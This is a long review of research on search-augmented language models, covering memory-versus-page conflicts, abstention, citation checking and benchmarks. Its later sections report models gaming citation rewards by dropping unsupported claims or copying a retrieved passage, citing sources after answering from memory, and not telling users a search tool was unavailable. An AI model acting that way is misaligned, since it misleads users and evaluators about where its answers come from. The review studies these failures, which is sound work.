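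The number of searches is not a reliable sign of quality either. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific research, systems that averaged fewer than two searches per question did badly and those with large search budgets did best. But in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question, and the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. One or two searches may be too few for a hard question, but many searches can also mean the agent isn't finding what it needs.

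### When memory and the page disagree

The knowledge a model learned in training still influences it after it starts searching. *SciExplore* found that agents often guess an answer from memory and then search mainly to confirm or rule out the guess, while human experts tend to narrow the search with filters and specific names. Models also include claims from memory in the finished answer. When Amani and colleagues split answers written after a search into single claims, at least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any page the search had returned. For ChatGPT, these claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them.

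If a retrieved page contradicts what a model remembers, the model has to favor one of them. Walters and colleagues looked inside three open models to study how they do this. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every position in the text. Normally, only the last layer's vector is converted into scores for the possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough estimate of which answer the model favors at each layer.

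The researchers used questions about players who had changed clubs. Every prompt began with a short list of facts that gave the player's old club, and one version also contained the player's current Wikipedia page. They compared the two clubs' scores at the point where the model was about to name one:

Δnew = new club's score with the page − new club's score without it

Δold = old club's score with the page − old club's score without it

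For example, Anthony Gordon moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. In qwen3-8b's layers near the output, adding his page to the prompt raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, a relative gain of 21.55 for Barcelona. The model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

The table shows the average changes over the top third of the layers. The sizes are comparable only within a model.

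| Model | Club the model named | Cases | Δnew | Δold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | New | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| gemma-4-31b | Old | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
| qwen3-8b | New | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| qwen3-8b | Old | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |

Even when the models answered wrongly, the page raised the new club's score on average, but by less than in the successful cases, and it lowered the old club's score much less. In the failures of qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the new club typically ranked higher for part of the upper layers, and the old club overtook it in the last few. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

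The experiment doesn't isolate memory, because the prompt named the old club, so the conflict was between two pieces of text as well as between text and memory. The measurement is also rough. It tracks only the first tokens of the words in a club's name, and its leading club matched the model's actual answer about 85% of the time. Finally, the researchers observed the scores without changing them, so they don't know whether suppressing the old club inside the model would correct the answer.

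Putting the right page in the prompt reduced the errors. Walters and colleagues gave three models 50 false claims that an athlete still played for a former club. When gemma-4-31b had to find the player's page in a list of results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims, all without opening a page. When the page was already in the prompt, it accepted none. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. In a real system, the right page isn't known in advance, but the software could open the top few results and insert their text, which would take up space in the model's input.

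The other change was to repeat the question. An agent may read thousands of words of web pages between reading the user's question and answering it. The researchers reran 157 failed attempts to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, this time repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened. The models got 41 of them (26%) right. The rerun covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the repetition might have made wrong. Repeating the prompt this way also can't help a model that opens no pages, which may be why gemma-4-31b corrected only 1 of its 22 failures.

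### Whether to answer

A model should abstain when a question has no answer. In their work on sufficient context, Joren and colleagues found that irrelevant passages make models less likely to abstain. Xie and colleagues tested models on questions that no passage could answer. They matched 594 unanswerable questions of three kinds with 594 answerable ones of similar length and subject. The table gives examples and the average share of unanswerable questions on which nine models abstained.

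| Problem | Unanswerable question | Answerable counterpart | Abstained, no search | Abstained, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% |

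Pointing out a false premise or asking which Georgia the user means counts as abstaining. A language model judged the responses and agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100.

With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their average rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognizing unanswerable questions.

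In some cases, search misleads a model. When asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini without search replied that dragons are mythical. With search, it found lizards called water dragons and listed two species that might eat the rat, reversing the question. Kimi-K2 without search said that nobody had established a location for Atlantis. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

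Xie and colleagues use the term negative evidence for text indicating that a question has no answer, for example because the facts are unknown. It made up only 13% to 22% of the documents that the five models they examined retrieved for unanswerable questions. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when a search returned only negative evidence, and 16% to 20% of the time when it returned none. Some of this gap probably exists because negative evidence is easiest to find for plainly unanswerable questions. To test whether adding more would help, the researchers wrote ten documents for each question explaining why the information was unavailable, and put them in the collection. Abstention in six models rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The new documents may have ranked too low to appear in the results, or ordinary documents may have outnumbered them.

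A system can also abstain when confidence is low, as GopherCite did using its reward model's scores. A model's own statement of confidence is less useful for this once it can search. Kale asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 on 783 questions about settled facts, and compared the ratings with how often the answers were right. Without search, the average gap was 0.10 for GPT-5-mini and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With search, both models answered more questions correctly, but the gaps grew to 0.27 and 0.21.

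Instructions helped more. Xie and colleagues told the same six models that a question might be unanswerable and that they could answer "I don't know", which raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%. Adding a few worked examples raised it to 63.4%. With the examples, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6% because the models sometimes abstained when they could have answered.

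Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what users ask. If a fraction *u* of questions is unanswerable, the examples change the overall share of correct responses by

13.2 · u − 1.8 · (1 − u) percentage points

This is positive when *u* is above 12%, or about one question in eight. The threshold is lower if wrong answers do more harm than unnecessary abstentions.

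## Checking whether an answer is supported by its sources

A long answer is usually only partly right, so evaluators split it into single claims, match each claim to its citation, and judge whether the cited text supports it. For example, "Thierry Henry was born in 1977 and played for Arsenal" contains two claims, and a page about his childhood may support only the first. Whether a claim is true is a separate judgment, which may need evidence from other sources.

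Software can do most of the checking. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the links in a report, downloads the pages and has a language model judge each claim against its page. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the system applies it to every uncited sentence before it. Models often cite this way, but the rule can make an earlier claim look unsupported when the link was meant only for the last sentence.

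### What the scores measure

Two scores are standard, and Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, define them as follows:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims

citation precision = citations that at least partly support their claim / all citations

Citation recall falls when claims lack support, and citation precision falls when a model adds useless citations, for example by attaching five pages to every sentence whether or not they all support it.

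Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Its sources support seven of them, and six of those seven are true. Two of the three unsupported claims are also true.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

If an answer makes ten claims, six might be true and supported by their citations, two true but unsupported, one false but supported, and one false and unsupported. Support (citation recall) is then 70% and truth is 80%. The support score counts the supported false claim as a success and penalizes the two unsupported true claims as much as the unsupported false one. The truth score doesn't show that a reader can't confirm two of the eight true claims from the citations. Even together, the two scores don't determine how many claims are both true and supported, since they are consistent with any number from five to seven.

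GopherCite's answers can be supported by their sources and still be false, so scores for support and for truth can differ widely. The published names for these scores can also be confusing. Onweller and colleagues call their support score "factual accuracy", although a true claim scores zero if the cited page doesn't mention it.

### ALCE, FActScore and SAFE

The first widely used automatic test of citations was ALCE, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It relies on a natural language inference model, a fairly small model trained to decide whether one text implies another. If φ(text, sentence) is 1 when the text implies the sentence and 0 otherwise, then

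recall of a sentence = φ(all its cited passages joined together, sentence)

A sentence with no citation scores 0. For precision, ALCE counts a citation as irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence alone but the other cited passages together can.

ALCE matched human judgments 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Partial support causes many of its mistakes. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives the example of a sentence with two facts and two citations. One citation supports both facts, and the other supports only the second. ALCE marks the narrower citation as redundant, although a reader might well want it. Long passages are also a problem because they may not fit into the inference model.

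*FActScore* (2023) splits a text into atomic facts, each a single piece of information, and reports the percentage that a chosen source supports. In one comparison, two texts score 66.7% and 10.0%, where earlier methods would have given both zero for containing any error. An automated version estimates a model's overall score with an error below 2%, but mistakes about single facts can cancel out in that score.

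SAFE, a method from *Long-form factuality in large language models*, has a language model search Google for each fact in an answer and judge the fact from the results. It agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times, so the workers were wrong in many of these cases. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers.

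Of the three methods, only ALCE checks an answer against the sources it cites. FActScore compares the answer with a fixed source. SAFE compares it with search results, which comes closer to testing whether the answer is true, provided the pages found are accurate.

### Language models as judges

By 2026, evaluators mostly used general-purpose language models with written instructions as judges. Onweller and colleagues used such a judge to check reports by 14 models. For the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who checked only that the links worked and the pages looked relevant would therefore overestimate how well the sources supported the reports.

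Answers were less well supported by their sources when models could make more tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when combining so many pages. The rule for assigning citations may also lower the scores if longer reports have more uncited sentences before each link.

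Model judges are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. Hwang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments of computer science reports with those of human experts. The model and the experts agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was too lenient.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found the opposite. They planted errors in a report, such as a sentence describing the Taylor series as a finite sum when the cited textbook says it is infinite. Eight judges caught at least about 86% of even the subtlest errors, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the supported claims. A judge that rejects 30% of supported claims would accept only about five of the seven supported claims in the example above, and report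 50% support instead of 70%. Leung and colleagues built on Onweller's system, so the low scores in the earlier study may partly reflect a strict judge.

Checkers and annotators sometimes disagree about how strict to be. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that this annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Agreement is harder to reach when verdicts are more detailed. *GANDR* (2026), a checker for legal answers, sorts claims into four categories. It chose the same category as two law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims. Often the checker and the annotators both classified a claim as lacking support but disagreed about what was wrong with it.

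Even a small model can classify citations well when the categories are clear. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on five ways of classifying citations. The model's agreement with the majority of three people ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even high agreement covers only the claims that the judge sees. GANDR's annotators worked from the checker's own list of claims, so they couldn't notice any that it had dropped. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation mistakes to the steps of a research agent that caused them, but it leaves out numbers in tables, where a wrong figure could do a lot of damage.

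### Using search to judge truth

Judging whether a claim is true usually takes evidence beyond the cited page. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker called Loki, which resembles SAFE. Loki splits an answer into claims, picks those worth checking, writes search queries, retrieves evidence for and against, and gives a verdict. GPT-5.4-mini does every step except the search.

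*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much search helps language models detect factual errors. Language models altered true passages to introduce the errors, for instance by saying that Samsung's televisions use an operating system that LG uses. Half the test passages contained an error, so guessing would score about 50%. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85% on the English passages, but most of the 14 models scored between 50% and 70%. Finding and correcting the exact error was harder.

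The researchers then gave web search results to five Qwen3 models. On average, the models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and were less often uncertain. Search generally helped more than letting the models reason at length. Weaker models gained the most, but they could still do worse than the best models did without search, because the search results were sometimes incomplete or off-topic and weaker models had trouble using them. The test's errors were artificial, but scores correlated strongly with the ability to spot natural ones.

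### Citations that did not shape the answer

A citation can pass a support check even if the cited document played no part in producing the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a passage that agrees. Its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the passage. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement.

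Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. The model answered each question from five passages. They then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and ran the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it.

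Among the answers that repeated the planted phrase, the model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when the passage was random. The 57% figure applies only to planted phrases in the condition with the highest rate, though Wallat and colleagues summarize it as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. The experiment shows that citations can follow matching words, but it doesn't measure what share of ordinary citations point to sources the model didn't use.

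*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reran the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison with no planted phrase. The comparison mattered most for passages the model had already cited for something else, because the model cited every one of them again without a planted phrase. A high raw rate for those passages therefore means little. For relevant but uncited passages, the planted phrase attracted the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 3% on a set based on web pages.

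In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in its input.

Neither experiment shows whether the answer itself came from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused* by replacing a value, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that gives the false value must have used the passages, and one that gives the original must have relied on memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate generally rose with model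 size.

The figures depend on how implausible the change is. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the dates moved by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when they moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of its answers, that model reported the false date but also gave the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong, which the researchers hadn't planned for.

The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for their other claims. Automatic support checks couldn't distinguish the two kinds of claim. Abbas and colleagues think this is unavoidable, since a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would pass such a claim. In their experiment, though, the cited passage no longer contained the date in the answer, so a good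 checker should have rejected the claim. The failure shows that the inference models they used are poor at detecting a changed date.

Comparing the probability the model assigned to the disputed word with and without the passages gave a better signal. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this method ranks them correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Abbas and colleagues still consider it too inaccurate to act on, because claims from memory are rare and false alarms would be common. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that produce citations and tries to suppress spurious citations, on the grounds that no one can tell from outputs alone whether the model used a document.

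An after-the-fact citation does little harm to a reader who only wants to confirm a date, but more to an institution that relies on editing its documents to control what a model says. If the model was answering from memory, it may keep giving the old answer after the documents change.

Outsiders can't easily rewrite the pages that a commercial chatbot retrieves, so Amani and colleagues traced claims to sources by comparing their content. Their September 2026 study includes conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. For each claim, a language model looked for support in the citation that followed it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages the search returned but the answer didn't cite. The model's verdicts matched human verdicts 93% of the time.

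The citation next to a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. The rest matched nothing the search returned and may have come from the model's memory. ChatGPT's claims backed only by uncited pages scored 3.33 out of 5 for factual accuracy, much closer to the score for claims backed by the adjacent citation than to the lower score for claims with no match. A missing citation therefore seems to affect how easily readers can check a claim more than how accurate the claim is. But a match doesn't prove where a claim came from, since the model may have remembered something that also appears in a retrieved page.

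### Checkers as training rewards

A checker's score can also serve as a reward for training the model that writes the answers. If the checker looks up evidence itself, as SAFE does, it becomes a reward model that uses tools.

Without any training, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. Average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% and the answers scored higher for fluency, but the share of correct short answers they included stayed at about 40%. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) used rewards during training, and recent search agents such as DR Tulu are also rewarded for citations that support their claims.

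Rewarding only correct answers doesn't seem to make citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other teams had built by training it with such rewards. Two of the agents followed planted phrases about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The test could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. Rewarding answers that their citations support wouldn't necessarily help either, because a model can get the full reward by choosing an answer first and finding a source for it afterward.

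A model can most easily exploit a reward for supported claims by saying less. Suppose the reward is the share of claims that the sources support, and an answer makes ten claims, seven of them supported. It scores 0.7. If the model drops the three unsupported claims, the score rises to 1, even if two of those were true and one of the remaining seven is false. An answer with a single safe claim would also score 1.

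*Long-form factuality in large language models* proposes a score that takes length into account. The user's preferred number of facts is K, precision is the share of claims with support, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

With K set to 10, the three versions of the answer compare as follows:

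| Answer | Supported claims | Share supported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 7 of 10 | 1.00 × 0.7 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unsupported claims dropped | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| One safe claim | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The model still gains by leaving out claims it can't support, but no longer by saying almost nothing. A high K, however, would reward the model for padding its answer with easy facts that nobody asked for. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to write more factual long answers, uses a K of 100 for its main evaluation, which would be high enough to encourage padding if it were used in a reward.

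Models can also exploit the way a checker works. Gao and colleagues found that copying out the top retrieved passage and citing it gets an almost perfect citation score. Their benchmark, ALCE, detects this only because it also measures fluency and correctness. The copied text scores poorly on fluency because it is unnaturally long, and a shortened copy scores poorly on correctness because it leaves out much of the answer.

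Errors in the judge matter more in training than in evaluation, because the model learns from them. Leung and colleagues warn that a judge that is too strict could teach a model to hedge or cite less, while one that is too lenient could teach it to give bad citations. They tested judges without training a model on them, so this is a prediction. They also cite 2026 work by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which training against weak judges raised the scores those judges gave, but the gains didn't carry over to stronger judges. Costs in Leung's test varied by a factor of 49, yet no model was clearly best at judging support, so a more expensive judge isn't necessarily better.

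### Whether readers check

Citations protect a reader only if someone opens them. Ceron and colleagues cite two studies, from 2025 and 2026, which found that people trust a chatbot's answers more when it has web search. Some of this extra trust may be reasonable, because search often makes answers more accurate. But a reader can also trust an answer because it has links, without opening any of them, and measurements of trust don't show how often this happens.

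Checking an answer thoroughly takes a long time. Hwang and colleagues paid experts to read and rank sets of three reports, which took 45 to 50 minutes per set. When the experts also checked citations, they looked at only five to eight central claims in each report, which is still more than most people will do when they ask a chatbot a question.

A quick check is better than nothing. If a reader picks two of the ten claims in the earlier example at random and opens their sources, the chance of finding at least one unsupported claim is

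1 − (7/10 · 6/9) ≈ 53%

The chance of picking the claim that is both unsupported and false is only 20%, and the false claim that has a source would pass the check. Checking sources catches outdated answers more easily, since Walters and colleagues found that the citations in those answers usually lead to a page that contradicts them.

Many questions have no answer that a single page could confirm. Ceron and colleagues classified 60% of the information-seeking questions in their data as analytical, meaning that they ask for things like comparisons, predictions or advice. Even when a source supports every fact in such an answer, the reader may still have to decide whether the advice is good. The three models they tested often encouraged users to rely on them too much, and web search did not consistently make their answers more reliable, fair or safe.

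## Measuring how much search and retrieval improve accuracy

Search greatly improves a model's accuracy on some questions and barely changes it on others. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the effect ranged from cutting the error rate by almost three quarters to making answers slightly less accurate. Some of this variation comes from measurement, since many published figures compare different models, different questions or both.

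### What a fair comparison needs

The basic test is to ask one model the same questions with and without search. Comparing a new model that can search with an old one that can't doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from search. Recording whether the model searched also helps. In the PolitiFact study by DeVerna and colleagues, search didn't seem to make Gemini 2.0 Flash more accurate, but the model may hardly have used it.

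The choice of questions can exaggerate the benefit of retrieval. Test designers favor obscure questions, which a lookup helps with most, because models already answer the easy ones. A fair comparison therefore also includes questions that real users asked.

Abstentions need a separate count. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
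| Without search | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| With search | 68 | 27 | 5 |

Accuracy has risen by eight points, but the model also gives seven more wrong answers per 100 questions. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the net benefit is 8 − 7*c*, which is positive only when *c* is below about 1.14. Such a drop in abstentions is plausible, since Xie and colleagues found that models with search tend to abstain less on unanswerable questions.

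The same problem affects comparisons between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### Developers' own figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a fairly clean comparison. It gives hallucination rates for long factual answers to three sets of prompts. LongFact-Concepts asks about general ideas, LongFact-Objects asks about particular people, places and events, and the FActScore prompts ask for biographies. One chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, covers models working from memory, and another, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, covers models that could use the web. The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, had these rates:

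| Prompts | Browsing off | Browsing on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 36% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 43% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |

The reduction was largest for biographies, which depend on dates and other details that a model can't work out from general knowledge. Weaker models had more room to improve. The FActScore rate ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% across the seven models in the first chart and from 1.0% to 5.7% across the five that also appear in the second, although the weakest model may be one of the two that OpenAI left out.

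Error rates were higher in real conversations. According to a third chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major error. The chart has no figures for the same conversations with browsing off, so it can't show how much search helped real users.

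OpenAI's more recent cards compare one model with another rather than comparing results with and without search. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) used a grading model with web access to find errors in responses to three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The gain could come from better memory, better searching or greater caution.

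OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again uses conversations that users had flagged, and finds that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use. The card also describes a test in which a task needs search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol's rate of failing to mention the missing tool was ten times Astra's. A user who isn't told may assume that the model looked up an answer it gave from memory.

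OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave one hallucination rate for each model, and the rates changed twice within about a day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that they were first 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then 2% and 9.4%, and then 4.2% and 12.2% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the setup. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card barely describes the hallucination test and doesn't give the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

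### Google's FACTS tests

Google's FACTS suite has separate tests for answering from memory, answering with search and answering from a supplied document, along with a fourth test on images. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report scores for 15 models, including these six:

| Model | Memory | Search | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
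| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

The search score is higher than the memory score by 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 52 for GPT-5 mini, but the two tests use different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much search adds. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-generated summary for journalists, attributes the gap to search and recommends search-enabled tools on that basis.

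The memory test has 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The researchers started with subjects that interest many users, picked the least popular of those, and kept the questions that were difficult for a group of open models. According to The Decoder, the search test covers topics missing from the training data or questions that need specific details. The gap between the scores therefore depends partly on how hard each set is. Measuring the effect of search would require running the same questions with and without it.

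Comparing two models on the same test is more reliable. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search test and 35% lower on the memory test. However, its score for answering from a supplied document was 69.0, down from 74.2, which is a larger drop than the margin of error of about two points on each score. Better search results can therefore accompany worse use of a supplied document. The gap between the two scores is even larger for o3, which scored 74.8 on search and 36.2 on supplied documents.

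The memory scores also don't show how often each model declined to answer, which varied widely. Hacks/Hackers reports that GPT-5 declined 13% of the memory questions and Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45%. GPT-5 answered 55.8% correctly and Claude 4 Sonnet 20.4%, which leaves about 31% and 35% wrong, respectively. The two models therefore gave similar numbers of wrong answers, even though GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right ones.

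### Questions from real users

Ceron and colleagues ran a same-model comparison on questions that people had typed into chatbots. Three of the four source collections contain conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots, and the fourth contains prompts donated by about 1,000 people in a survey. Annotators picked out 3,077 requests for information on subjects where a bad answer could do harm, such as health, money, law and personal safety.

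They labeled 1,162 of these as factoid questions, meaning a single source could settle them. One example is whether someone allergic to the antibiotic azithromycin can take amoxicillin. The other 1,915 were analytical. The researchers measured factual accuracy only on the factoid questions, using the automatic checker Loki and a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Without search | With search | Change |
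|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 | +0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 | −0.026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 | +0.049 |

Only Gemini's gain was statistically significant, and it closed more than a third of the gap between Gemini's original score and a perfect one. The statistical test was only for improvements, so it can't show whether Claude's drop was due to chance. Amani and colleagues also found a small drop in accuracy when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 search, using different questions and judges. Together, the two small drops make it unlikely that search greatly improves this model's accuracy on everyday questions, though they don't prove that search reduces it.

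Source quality doesn't explain why Gemini gained most. The site Media Bias Fact Check gave a high credibility rating to 77.0% of the informational websites that GPT-5.4 found for factoid questions, compared with 67.1% for Claude and 63.2% for Gemini. GPT-5.4 also drew on far fewer domains (802) than Gemini (4,950) or Claude (5,844). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a light model, and Ceron and colleagues suggest that small models may benefit more from retrieved documents, but they can't test this because the companies don't publish model sizes.

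The study probably understates the value of search. The questions date from 2023 to 2025, so models released in 2026 may have learned many of the answers in training, and the set contains no questions about later events. The checker is a language model that searches the web, so it could also miss errors that come from misleading pages. The study does show that search does little to improve these models' answers to many ordinary factual questions, because those answers are already mostly right.

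### Legal research tools

Legal publishers sell research assistants that retrieve cases and statutes from the publishers' own databases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these assistants, and GPT-4 without retrieval, on 202 questions. Some were general research questions, some depended on a particular court or date, some asked for simple facts, and some contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it.

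GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's assistant on 33%, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI on about 17% each. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers both correct and properly supported. But Westlaw's assistant was less accurate than GPT-4 (42% versus 49%). It hallucinated less than GPT-4 partly because it more often gave an incomplete answer or none. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

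These comparisons are between products, and the commercial tools may also use different models and instructions, so the differences can't be attributed to retrieval alone. Some errors also can't be fixed by retrieval alone. Asked about the constitutional standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case that closely matches the question, but recognizing that it no longer applies requires reading a later case and understanding how the two relate.

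*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a later experiment by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, examined the work people produce with such tools. In it, 127 law students completed legal assignments with no AI, with the reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Their work contained about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as without AI, and more with o1-preview. This comparison also involves two different products, but it includes the errors people make unaided, which most tests of models leave out.

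### Medical questions

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models with and without retrieval on five sets of medical questions. Retrieval raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 73.4% to 80.0%. Most of that gain came from PubMedQA, whose questions are about the findings of particular studies. Accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 39.6% to 70.6%, helped by a document collection that included research abstracts. Accuracy on questions from American medical licensing exams fell slightly, from 84.0% to 82.8%. GPT-4 could already answer most of the exam questions without retrieval, but models can rarely recall the result of an individual study.

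A model can become more accurate and still cite sources that don't support its statements. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which splits medical answers into statements and checks each one against the sources the model gives. The researchers used it on seven models, with 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half its responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

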